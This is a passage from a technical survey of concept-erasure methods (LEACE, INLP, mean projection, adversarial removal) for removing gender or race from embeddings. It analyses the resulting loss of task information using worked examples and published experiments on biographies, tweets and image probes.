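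Proposition 1 holds whatever the shape of the data, and for every eraser that achieves linear guardedness, including SPLINCE. However, it covers only averages of linear scores, so it does not determine how many people a classifier will get wrong. A nonlinear classifier may still use information about occupation that linear ones cannot.

### Which comparisons suffer

To turn the shift into a loss of accuracy, He and colleagues also assume, in Corollary 1, that the score is normally distributed with the same variance in each of the four groups. The AUROC for occupation is an average over pairs of one nurse and one surgeon, and these pairs can be grouped by gender.

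Suppose that within each gender, nurses score Δ standard deviations above surgeons. For two people of the same gender, the AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If a female nurse is compared with a male surgeon, the shift works against the correct ranking, and the AUROC is

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2).

For a male nurse and a female surgeon, the shift helps, and 1 − β becomes 1 + β. In the example, Δ = 2/0.64 = 3.12 after erasure, which gives the following results:

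| Nurse and surgeon compared | Share of pairs | AUROC from x₁ | AUROC from s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, male surgeon | 81% | 0.998 | 0.67 |
| Two people of the same gender | 18% | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| Male nurse, female surgeon | 1% | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.998 | 0.73 |

Almost all of the loss comes from pairs that follow the association. The gain on pairs that go against it cannot make up for this loss in this example, because there are always fewer of them when β is positive. As β approaches 1, nearly every cross-gender pair follows the association, and the AUROC for these pairs approaches 0.5.

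The formula can also estimate the loss before erasure. The user measures how well a classifier ranks nurses above surgeons within each gender on the original embeddings, assumes that erasure will not change this, and applies the shift. For x₁, Δ is 4, so the predicted AUROC for a female nurse and a male surgeon is 0.71. The true figure is lower, at 0.67, because s also includes the noise from x₂.

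He et al. checked the corollary on simulated 64-dimensional embeddings, with 40,000 examples in each of 27 settings. They varied the correlation between the attributes, the angle between their directions and the number of random directions deleted after LEACE. The formula used within-group AUROCs measured after erasure to predict the loss on cross-group pairs, with an average error of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.011. With skewed or heavy-tailed noise, the error was 0.002 to 0.004.

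Sample size made more difference than the shape of the noise. With about 31 fitting examples per dimension, the formula overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, because the eraser only partly equalised the means on new data. When He and colleagues added the remaining difference in means to the formula, the error fell to 0.001 to 0.003. An eraser fitted on too few examples can therefore appear to preserve occupation better because it has removed less of gender.

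### When erasure has to be complete

A stricter requirement is that the edited embedding be statistically independent of gender, so that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict gender from it. The second part of Proposition 1 extends the conflict to this case. If gender and occupation are associated, no score computed from such an embedding can be both informative about occupation and independent of gender within each occupation. He and colleagues point out that fair classification researchers already knew of this incompatibility.

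*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper limit on what can survive. If the edited embedding X′ contains no information about Z, the information it keeps about the original satisfies

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z).

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. By the same reasoning, X′ can contain at most H(W | Z) of information about occupation. In the example, the uncertainty about occupation is one bit, which falls to 0.47 bits once gender is known. Perfect erasure must therefore destroy more than half of the information about occupation, even if the original embedding had no noise. In that case, linear erasure would not reduce accuracy, but a nonlinear classifier could still recover both attributes perfectly.

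If a classifier's decisions are independent of gender, it must label the same share t of women and of men as nurses. Since 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, it misclassifies at least |0.9 − t| of the women and at least |t − 0.1| of the men. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so such a classifier can be right at most 60% of the time. The 66.0% achieved with s is above this limit only because s is not independent of gender. A guarantee weaker than independence leaves more information about occupation for the same reason that it leaves more about gender.

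*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tests how the loss spreads across an embedding, using simulated data with three hidden quantities. The concept to erase depended only on the first quantity. This dependence ranged from none (0) to complete (1) over nine settings, each with a newly trained nonlinear eraser. At every setting, a neural network predicting the concept stayed near chance, and the other two quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first became harder to recover as the dependence grew, though most of it survived up to a dependence of 0.5.

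### Forced and avoidable losses

Not every loss seen in an experiment comes from this conflict. Some of it is forced by the guarantee, some comes from the choice of range, and some from deleting more directions than the guarantee requires. The two-coordinate example separates them:

| Edit | Frozen classifier using x₁ | Refitted linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| LEACE or mean projection | 66.0% | 66.0% |
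| Same kernel, but x₁ always set to 0 | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Both directions deleted | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A linear classifier on the edited embedding is also a linear classifier on the original one, with weights orthogonal to c. LEACE and mean projection delete only c, so they leave all such classifiers available. The drop from 98.5% to 66.0% is therefore due to linear guardedness itself, and no affine edit that guards gender can reduce it. A smaller drop would require a different guarantee.

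**Loss caused by the range.** In the third row, the edit replaces the embedding with (0, x₂ − 1.25x₁). The second coordinate is −1.25s, so the edit keeps everything that LEACE keeps, and a refitted classifier performs as well as it would after LEACE. But a frozen classifier that uses only x₁ now receives 0 for everyone, so it can't tell people apart. Holstege and colleagues point out that the range also matters when training penalises large weights, because a classifier needs larger weights to use a signal that the projection has shrunk.

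Choosing a different range for the projection cannot recover what its kernel has removed. SPLINCE would restore the original average difference of 2 between nurses and surgeons on x₁ by multiplying s by 2.8. This scales the noise as much as the signal, so accuracy stays at 66.0%. Restoring the average difference can still help a frozen classifier that compares several occupations or uses a threshold other than zero.

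In language models, the choice of range can matter a great deal. After erasure with SAL, LLaMA 7B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, but after erasure with LEACE it still did much better than that baseline. SAL harmed prediction more than LEACE in all seven models that Belrose and colleagues tested.

**Loss from deleting too much.** In the example, a second deletion leaves nothing. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions can lose a few with little harm, but INLP often deletes many more than the guarantee requires. Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the deletion because several directions can each capture part of an attribute, so a new classifier can often still predict gender after the first classifier's direction is deleted. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain this geometrically. The support vector machines they used as INLP's probes set the boundary from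 the points near the edges of the two classes. Deleting the direction perpendicular to that boundary can leave most of the points in the two classes separated.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared INLP with a single mean projection on word embeddings to find out what INLP's extra deletions do. INLP did better on two of three tests for gender bias and on SimLex-999, which tests how well distances between words match human judgements of similarity (a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373). But mean projection followed by deleting random directions produced the same improvements, so INLP's higher scores are not evidence that it removed gender more precisely.

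Deleting more than necessary can also change a scientific conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP had deleted over twenty times as many dimensions as LEACE did, so its result at layer 6 may reflect the loss of other information.

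A single accuracy figure from one eraser and one classifier mixes the three losses, but an experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time. Refitting an unpenalised linear classifier after LEACE measures the forced loss. Testing the frozen classifier on the same embeddings shows how much more is lost because it was not refitted. Repeating that test with another projection that has the same kernel shows how much of this additional loss depends on the projection's range. Comparing refitted classifiers after LEACE and after INLP measures the loss from the extra directions INLP removes.

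## When a trained classifier chooses what to delete

LEACE and mean projection compute the direction to delete from class means and covariances. INLP and adversarial removal instead train a classifier to predict Z and try to remove whatever it uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that such a classifier is a poor way to choose what to delete. Even when an embedding encodes gender perfectly and separately from occupation, a classifier trained to predict gender may also use occupation, and removing what it uses then damages the information about occupation.

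### How INLP works

INLP repeatedly trains a linear probe for Z and deletes the direction the probe uses. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues project the original embeddings to remove their components along every direction found so far. After the projection, the latest probe's unit weight vector w satisfies w·x = 0 for every embedding x, so that probe gives every example the same score.

Disabling one probe is not enough to guard Z. The projection must remove c = Cov(X, Z), which points along the line between the class means. Projecting out the probe's unit weight vector w turns c into c − (w·c)w, which is zero only if w is parallel to c. Otherwise the class means still differ, and the next probe can use the difference to predict Z. INLP therefore has to repeat its projection, whereas mean projection needs only one.

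### Why a perfect probe still uses occupation

The argument of Kumar and colleagues starts from three premises about the embedding:

- It consists of two separate blocks of coordinates, x_W for the task and x_Z for the concept to be erased. A coordinate belongs to x_Z if changing the concept in the input changes its value.
- A linear boundary that uses x_Z alone gives the correct value of Z for every training example.
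- Take the best probe that uses only x_Z, and find the examples nearest its boundary, which are called margin points. Among these examples, x_W alone also separates the two values of Z.

They also assume that the embeddings are centred and that training maximises the margin. A max-margin classifier classifies every example correctly and keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest one. Support vector machines are trained to find this boundary, and logistic regression approaches it if the classes are separable and training goes on long enough.

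Lemma 3.1 states that the probe gives some weight to x_W under these conditions. The first two premises make gender as easy to predict as possible, and accuracy is already 100% without x_W. The probe still uses x_W because doing so widens the margin.

An example with four groups of people shows how a trained gender probe can also rely on occupation. The feature x₁ records occupation, with nurses at 1 and surgeons at −1, and x₂ records gender, with women positive and men negative. The rarer groups, male nurses and female surgeons, lie further from the gender boundary than the common ones. The table's middle columns give each group's score under a probe that uses only x₂ and under the max-margin probe, whose weights are (0.71, 0.71).

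| Group | (x₁, x₂) | Score from x₂ alone | Max-margin score | Embedding after one INLP round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeons | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Male nurses | (1, −3) | −3 | −1.41 | (2, −2) |
| Female surgeons | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |

Both probes give every woman a positive score and every man a negative one. When the probe uses only x₂, the nearest people are 1 unit from the boundary. Tilting the boundary moves it away from female nurses and male surgeons and closer to the other two groups, until all four groups are 1.41 units away. The max-margin probe therefore weights occupation and gender equally.

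The general proof uses the same tilt, turning the probe's weights by a small angle θ towards a direction in x_W that separates the margin points. The contribution of x_Z to the score shrinks by a factor of cos θ, while x_W adds a term proportional to sin θ. At six degrees, cos θ is 0.995 and sin θ is 0.105, so the loss is half a per cent and the gain is usually much larger. For a small enough angle, every margin point moves away from the boundary. Some other examples may move towards it, but they started farther away than the margin points.

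The result depends mostly on the third premise. If male nurses were at (1, −1) and female surgeons at (−1, 1), any tilt would bring them closer than 1 to the boundary, and the best probe would ignore occupation. Kumar and colleagues prove that when x_Z is a single coordinate, the third premise is necessary as well as sufficient. The premise is most plausible when the association is strong and the dataset is small. With nine female nurses for every male one, the nurse nearest the gender boundary will probably be a woman, but if there are plenty of examples from all four groups, some male nurse is likely to lie just as near.

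### What INLP does with a tilted probe

The last column of the table shows the embeddings after INLP deletes the max-margin direction. The first coordinate is now (x₁ − x₂)/2, so it depends on gender as well as occupation. Before the deletion, a frozen occupation classifier that used the sign of x₁ classified everyone correctly without using gender. It now receives 0 for both female nurses and male surgeons, who make up most of the population, so it cannot distinguish them.

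This round also leaves gender detectable by a linear probe. If 90% of women are nurses and 90% of men are surgeons, women's embeddings now average −0.2 on the first coordinate and men's average 0.2. A second probe can use that difference to predict gender, and deleting the direction it uses sets every embedding to zero.

Theorem 3.2 generalises both steps. If the first probe uses both blocks, the projection mixes them, so each block then depends on the other. Later rounds cannot undo the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. If the first probe used x_W alone, INLP would damage the task features and leave the concept untouched, though Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely. Every new direction also shortens the embeddings, according to the theorem, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero. Deleting as many independent directions as there are dimensions does this to any embedding,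 so the result matters less in practice than how much of the embedding remains when INLP stops.

### Experiments on classifiers that ignored the attribute

To answer that question, Kumar and colleagues built task classifiers that had no reason to use the attribute, then ran INLP on their embeddings. Since such a classifier ignores Z, they reasoned, removing Z should not affect it. They used four datasets:

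| Dataset | Task (W) | Attribute to erase (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race, inferred partly from dialect |
| Synthetic text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

For the three real datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on examples that all had the same value of Z. On MultiNLI, for example, they trained only on sentences without negation words, so the classifier could not learn to rely on negation. They then froze the model and its task classifier and ran about 20 rounds of INLP on data with different values of κ, the share of examples on which the two labels agree. A κ of 0.5 means no association. If both labels are balanced, a κ of 0.8 corresponds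 to a correlation of 0.6.

Task accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI at every κ above 0.5, and it fell below 60% on the two Twitter datasets. On the synthetic text, where the features of each label were enough to predict it perfectly, accuracy also fell to 50%, and it fell faster when κ was higher. The embeddings of the real texts became shorter but did not shrink to zero, contrary to what Kumar and colleagues had expected from their theorem. They suggest this is because RoBERTa's embeddings also contain features unrelated to Z, which INLP does not target.

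Stopping INLP when task accuracy begins to fall, a common rule, did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues lengthened or shortened sentences in the synthetic text and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. With κ at 0.8, the change was about 25 percentage points when accuracy first dropped. The classifier initially ignored length, so INLP had made it depend on the attribute that INLP was meant to remove. The mixing in the four-group picture has the same effect.

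Retraining the task classifier after each round reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8 on all three datasets with reported results for this test. On the synthetic text with a κ of 0.8, sentence length still shifted the prediction by about 10 points when accuracy first dropped.

Some of this damage follows from the goal and would occur even with a perfect algorithm. A frozen classifier's output after the edit is a linear score of the edited embedding. By He and colleagues' proposition, if the labels are associated and the edit guards Z, that score cannot both distinguish the task classes on average and ignore Z within each class. An eraser that achieves guardedness therefore cannot leave such a classifier unaffected.

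When an embedding records the task without noise, guarding Z need not reduce accuracy at all. The synthetic text is clean, so INLP probably caused the collapse to chance by deleting too much.

### How adversarial removal works

Adversarial removal changes the encoder itself, training it to help the task classifier and hinder the adversary. With L_W and L_Z for the losses of these two classifiers, the adversary minimises L_Z, while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

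L_W − λL_Z.

The number λ sets the tradeoff between improving the encoder's task performance and reducing the adversary's accuracy. Training appears to have succeeded when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance.

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg tested whether an attribute is gone from the embeddings once the adversary's accuracy falls to chance. Their encoder was a small recurrent network that read tweets, and the task classifier and adversary each had one hidden layer. They balanced the data so that the task label carried no information about race, gender or age, which rules out imputation as an explanation for their results. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the embeddings. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets.

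For sentiment and race, the adversary ended at 49.0% and the attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, an attacker did better still, at 59.7%. The other combinations gave similar results, with the adversary always near 50%:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary and adversarial |
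|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance in the first row, but only about a sixth for gender. The gap between adversary and attacker may arise because the adversary trains on embeddings that change at every step, while the attacker trains on fixed ones.

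Attackers also beat the adversary on held-out portions of the encoder's own training data, reaching 64.3% for race on the mention task, so overfitting did not explain their success. Tweets that nearly every attacker classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg had suspected this because the encoder gets few chances during training to adjust its vectors for rare words.

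Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Larger adversaries did not reduce race leakage in the sentiment task, and at a λ of 5 the encoder failed to learn the task. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but training on the task failed with ten. When Elazar and Goldberg correlated sentiment with race through an 80/20 split in each sentiment class, the attacker reached 60.6% after standard adversarial training and 58.6% with five adversaries. They tested the attacker on balanced data here too, so it could not gain accuracy by guessing race from sentiment.

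### When an adversary cannot see the difference

The attackers in those experiments found information that the adversary had missed. Theorem 3.3 describes a different failure, in which even an optimally trained adversary cannot distinguish a good encoder from a bad one. Kumar and colleagues keep the embedding fixed and add one trainable linear layer on top. In their simplified setting, the task classifier and the adversary both end up using a single number from that layer.

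Ideally, this number would score occupation using only x_W. Suppose the lemma's premises hold with the roles reversed, so that gender separates nurses from surgeons among the people nearest the occupation boundary. Adding some of x_Z to the score then widens the margin between the occupations. With or without x_Z, the score is positive for every nurse and negative for every surgeon, so an adversary that guesses gender from the sign makes the same guesses. Including x_Z therefore serves the task better without changing the adversary's accuracy.

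With further assumptions about the examples nearest each boundary, the combined objective also favours the version that contains gender. Training would then move away from the ideal encoder even if it started there. This result depends on the adversary being so limited. An adversary that received several numbers, or could set its own threshold, might detect the added gender signal.

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues measured reliance on Z with a spuriousness score. They took the examples that go against the association, such as contradictions without negation words, and compared the classifier's accuracy A on them with the accuracy A* of a classifier trained not to use Z:

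ψ = |1 − A/A*|.

If the classifier trained without Z is right on 90% of these examples and the classifier under test on 63%, the score is 0.3. On the synthetic text, where the attribute could also be edited directly, the correlation between the two measures was 0.83 at one level of label noise and 0.95 at another. A high score can also reflect a general loss of accuracy, since a classifier that guesses at random would get 0.44 in this example even though it uses no information at all.

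On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. The adversary's accuracy stopped at a level that rose with κ instead of falling to 50%. This would be expected even if the encoder had removed every trace of negation, because the task features would still predict the negation label through their association with it. That accuracy therefore can't be used to tell whether any concept features remain. On the Twitter datasets, the score hardly improved. No λ between 0.00001 and 2 brought it to zero.

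Adversarial training also made good classifiers worse. Kumar and colleagues first trained classifiers on data with no association, which gave them low scores, and then applied adversarial training on data with the association. The scores rose on both MultiNLI and the synthetic text. But on synthetic text with noiseless labels, the setting closest to the theorem's assumptions, adversarial removal introduced no measurable reliance on length. The problem appeared when the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the labels, and it shrank as they increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These experiments show that the failure occurs, but they do not confirm that the margin argument explains it.

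Kumar and colleagues also object to Elazar and Goldberg's test, which counts an attribute as leaked if an attacker can predict it from the embeddings. They argue that an attacker's success does not prove that a task classifier uses the attribute, because the classifier may ignore some of the information in its input. This objection holds for a firm that wants to know whether one fixed classifier uses race. It is weaker if the firm shares the embeddings or later trains new classifiers on them, since another classifier may use information that the first one ignores. A low attacker score is still useful to the firm, because a classifier cannot use information that the embeddings do not contain.

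### How far the criticism of probes extends

The max-margin assumption is fairly close to how people have used INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines on word embeddings in which a linear classifier could initially separate the genders perfectly. Real embeddings probably do not consist of separate blocks for gender and everything else, though nobody can check this for the embeddings they used.

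The problem also arises without the assumption of separability. If the probe's gender feature is noisy, occupation provides useful evidence about gender, and any well-trained probe will use it to make fewer mistakes. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with noise of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, a least-squares probe for gender gives occupation about a third as much weight as gender. Kumar and colleagues designed their lemma to show that the problem remains even when using occupation would not reduce mistakes.

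Their own probes were not max-margin classifiers either. On the real datasets, each probe trained for a single pass through the data before INLP deleted its direction. Gradient descent from zero weights first moves along Cov(X, Z), which contains task information whenever the concept and task labels are associated and the embedding encodes the task. A briefly trained probe could therefore use task features for a reason unrelated to margins.

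Ravfogel and colleagues had already proposed a variant of INLP that avoids much of the tilt. In each round, it trains the probe only on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task, such as nurses. Occupation does not vary among nurses, so a feature that records only occupation cannot help predict gender. Kumar and colleagues use the same restriction to define a probe free of task features, but they describe training INLP's probes on the full dataset, so their results concern the basic algorithm. But in the two-coordinate example, the variant would delete x₂ and keep x₁, which still predicts gender correctly for 88.2% of people.

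### Choosing the direction without a probe

Mean projection avoids some of these difficulties because every example counts towards the class means, not only those near a boundary. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared it with INLP in 2022, they used the word embeddings and the 35 rounds of the original INLP study:

| | Mean projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, two classes | 50.6% after 1 deletion | 50.5% after 14 rounds |
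| Linear accuracy, three classes | 34.2% after 2 deletions | 34.9% after 12 rounds |
| Neural network's accuracy on gender | 81.6% | 85.0% after 35 rounds |
| Changed neighbours of 40 random words | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120 |
| Changed neighbours of 22 given names | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |

The third class consists of gender-neutral words, and each test word's neighbours are the three words closest to it. Mean projection disturbed the other words much less. Many of the new neighbours it gave to names were also names, whereas 46 of the 56 that INLP introduced were not regularly spelled names. Part of this difference arose because INLP ran for 35 rounds, when 12 to 14 would have matched mean projection. Stopping sooner would probably have changed fewer neighbours, but INLP would still have deleted more directions than necessary.

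LEACE trains no probe either, so neither the margin argument nor the prediction of total loss after many rounds applies to it.

LEACE also mixes task and concept features. If we remove the noise from the gender coordinate in the two-coordinate example, x₂ equals Z and the least-squares probe ignores occupation, with weights (0, 1). But the covariance with gender is still (0.8, 1), so LEACE changes the occupation coordinate from x₁ to x₁ − 0.8Z. An occupation classifier that ignored gender before the edit now depends on it, even though the probe isolated gender correctly. Kumar and colleagues attribute the mixing to a classifier's failure to isolate the concept, but in LEACE it results from the guarantee, which requires removing all covariance with the label.

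More recent evidence from image models also suggests that class means pick up much the same correlated features as trained probes. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet50, an image classifier, for 148 kinds of object such as cars and horses. For each object, they collected 50 images that did not contain it but that the probe wrongly classified as containing it. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second probe detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

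Part of that similarity comes from the design. The false positives are images that score high on the first probe, so a second probe trained to detect them tends to recover the first probe's direction, whatever that direction represents. Each probe also had far more dimensions than its 100 training images, which makes accidental correlations easy to fit. The pictures are more direct evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that strongly activated the car probe, and these contained road surfaces and vegetation. The building probe often responded to the upper corners of an image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

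They also computed directions from the difference between class means, which is the direction that mean projection deletes. These were very similar to the trained probes' directions, and visualisations of the two were usually indistinguishable. Labels record only that an object is present in the image. Probes that also learned from outlines, which mark where the object is, responded less to the background, such as the road around cars and the water around boats.

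## How much occupation and task information was lost

Published experiments differ widely in how much occupation and task information erasure removed. In one, occupation accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In another, a language model predicted text worse than it would have from word frequencies alone. Part of this variation comes from the erasure method. The rest depends on how strongly the attributes are associated, how many classes each has, whether researchers refit the classifier, and which examples they test on.

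### Biographies after INLP

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues measured the loss on the 393,423 Bias in Bios biographies that were still online. They represented each biography as a bag of words, as the sum of its words' FastText vectors (word embeddings similar to the Google News ones), and as BERT's final-layer embedding. The results are for a linear occupation classifier retrained after the edit. The last column gives the correlation, across the 28 occupations, between the TPR gap and the share of women.

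| Representation | INLP probes | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With BERT, accuracy fell by 5.7 points and the gap nearly halved. The high correlations before the edit mean that the classifier favoured women most in the occupations where women were most common. INLP weakened that pattern but did not eliminate it.

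Accuracy rose for the bag of words, and Ravfogel and colleagues do not explain why. The bag of words has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so 100 deletions affect only a small part of it. The deletions may also have removed some noise that the classifier had been overfitting to.

Each weight in the bag of words belongs to a word, so the weights also show which words the edit affected most. The four words whose weights changed most were "ms", "mr", "his" and "her", but others high on the list had no obvious link to gender. On average, the weights of gender-biased words changed only 1.23 times as much as those of the vocabulary as a whole, so much of the edit affected words it was not meant to neutralise.

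### What training within one occupation changes

These results come from the variant of INLP that trains each probe within a single occupation. With 300 rounds and 28 occupations, each occupation has about 11 probes. INLP removes each probe's direction from every biography, including those of people in other occupations.

The TPR gap also compares women and men within an occupation, so this variant targets what the experiment measures. However, it can leave features that encode only occupation, which still contain some information about gender.

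Deleting at most 28 directions, one for each occupation's difference in means, is enough to equalise the mean embeddings of women and men within every occupation. INLP deleted 300 directions from an embedding with 768 dimensions. Some of the extra directions may have predicted gender only in the training examples. For example, only about 900 of the training biographies belong to rappers, and a linear classifier with 768 weights can usually separate 900 examples whatever their labels. A probe trained on such a small occupation can therefore find a direction that predicts gender in its training examples but not in other biographies. Deleting that direction still removes any information about occupation that lies along it.

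### Why refitting restores both accuracy and bias

In the 2023 LEACE experiment on BERT embeddings of biographies, a frozen occupation classifier lost two points of accuracy, and its TPR gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. A refitted one lost only 1.2 points, but its gap was 0.158. (*LEACE* is vague about when the first classifier's training took place, but it describes the second as a refit, which implies that the first predates the edit.)

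The formula for LEACE suggests why the frozen classifier became fairer. Let w be the classifier's weights for "nurse". LEACE subtracts this amount from the nurse score of a biography x:

(w·c / g·c) g·(x − E[X]).

The last factor is the score of a linear gender probe. If women averaged a higher nurse score than men before the edit, w·c is positive. The edit then lowers the nurse score of biographies the probe classifies as female and raises it for those it classifies as male. This counteracts the original gap but also reduces accuracy, because most of the actual nurses are women.

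Refitting trains new weights for the 767 dimensions that remain, and the classifier will use any remaining feature that helps predict occupation. The 1.2 points still missing after refitting are therefore the better estimate of the information about occupation that a linear classifier can no longer use. The features it uses can include ones that differ between women and men in the same job, because guardedness equalises the averages for women and men only across all occupations together, and training does not penalise a gap between the two groups.

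The restored gap may differ from the old bias, however. The TPR gap reported here squares the differences before averaging them, so it does not show which gender the classifier favours. In the two-coordinate example, erasure reversed the direction of the gap. With the frozen classifier, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392 after LEACE but remained positive. *LEACE* does not report this correlation for the refitted classifier, so that classifier's gap of 0.158 could combine remnants of the old preference with new preferences in the opposite direction.

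With refitted classifiers, accuracy fell by 5.7 points after INLP and 1.2 points after LEACE. But INLP also left a much smaller gender gap, 0.095 compared with 0.158, although the two experiments started from slightly different baselines. INLP's larger accuracy loss probably came partly from removing gender information within occupations and partly from deleting far more directions than that required. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

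### Why 28 occupations lose less than two

A loss of one or two points is small compared with the two-coordinate example, where erasing gender lowered occupation accuracy from 98.5% to 66.0%. The number of occupations partly explains the difference. Under guardedness, a woman's expected nurse score must be lower than that of a man in the same occupation by βd, where β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are, and d is the distance between nurses and others.

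Suppose half of all people are women and 90% of nurses are women. With two equally common occupations, β is 0.8. With 28 equally common occupations, nurses make up 6.4% of women and 0.7% of men, so β is 0.057. The forced shift is one fourteenth as large, even though the gender balance among nurses is the same. The small losses measured on 28 occupations are therefore not a good guide to the losses for a firm that sorts applicants into only two jobs.

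More information is lost when the erased attribute has more classes, because the eraser must delete more directions and each deletion may remove something useful.

### Tweets with a controlled association

The association between gender and occupation in biographies collected from the web is fixed. To vary the strength of this kind of association, Ravfogel and colleagues used tweets labelled for sentiment by their emojis and for race by dialect. They kept the tweets evenly divided by race and by sentiment, and changed only how often the two labels occurred together. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English.

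They fed each tweet through DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and trained a small network on top to predict sentiment. They then ran INLP on the small network's hidden layer, again training each probe within one class, and retrained the final layer.

| Ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after | Accuracy the additive model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
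| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 66% |

When race and sentiment were not associated, INLP lowered accuracy by one percentage point. At a ratio of 0.8 it lowered accuracy by 17 points, but not all of that drop was a loss of information about sentiment. Accuracy before the edit rose with the ratio because race became useful evidence. At 0.8, a tweet's race label alone was enough to guess its sentiment correctly 80% of the time. On balanced tweets, where race doesn't help predict sentiment, the classifier reached 76%. About eight of the 17 points may therefore come from losing race as a shortcut, which was the purpose of the edit. The other nine points put accuracy below the 76% the classifier could reach without the help of race.

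The last column estimates the accuracy that would remain if an eraser guarded race over all the tweets. The estimate uses the additive model from the two-coordinate example, with no noise in the race feature and enough noise in the sentiment feature to give 76% accuracy on balanced data. The measured accuracies are within about one percentage point of the estimate at three of the four ratios, and six points below it at 0.7.

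That agreement is surprising, because this variant of INLP aims to remove race only within each sentiment class, not over all the tweets. In the additive model, an edit could do that without changing the sentiment feature, so accuracy would stay at 76%. The extra loss may have occurred because the small network had learned its hidden layer from the correlated tweets. If it used race as evidence about sentiment, the two probably shared directions before INLP began. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that more rounds reduce the gap further but lower accuracy, so each row of the table reflects one choice of how many rounds to run.

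### How the test set changes the answer

The rise from 76% to 84% before any edit shows why accuracy on correlated data is a poor measure of what an embedding contains. A classifier can get occupations right by recognising gender, and the test set gives it credit. In the two-coordinate example, where W is occupation and the correlation is 0.8, the same classifiers can be scored on a second test set in which the four groups are equally common:

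| Edit | Accuracy, correlated test set | Accuracy, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| None, classifier uses both coordinates | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| Occupation coordinate deleted, gender kept | 88.2% | 50.0% |
| LEACE | 66.0% | 81.0% |

Deleting the occupation coordinate lowers the classifier's score on the correlated test set by only ten points, because the classifier can still predict occupation from gender. Its score on the balanced test set shows that it has no other information about occupation. Nobody would choose this edit to erase gender, but an eraser that damages occupation features and leaves some gender information behind can also appear to preserve occupation information when it is tested on correlated data.

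For LEACE, the correlated test set exaggerates the loss instead. The edited score performs badly on female nurses and male surgeons, who make up 90% of that test set, and almost perfectly on male nurses and female surgeons. Weighting the groups equally reduces the measured loss from 32.5 points to about 14. A firm whose applicants resemble the training data would see the 32.5-point loss, but the 14-point figure is a better measure of how much occupation information remains in the embedding. Holstege and colleagues (2025) broke the correlation in their test data for this reason.

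Averaging can also hide losses in rare classes. Professors account for 30% of the original biographies and rappers for 0.35%. A classifier that stopped recognising rappers would lose at most about a third of a percentage point of average accuracy, much less than the two-point drop caused by LEACE.

### Part of speech and the choice of eraser

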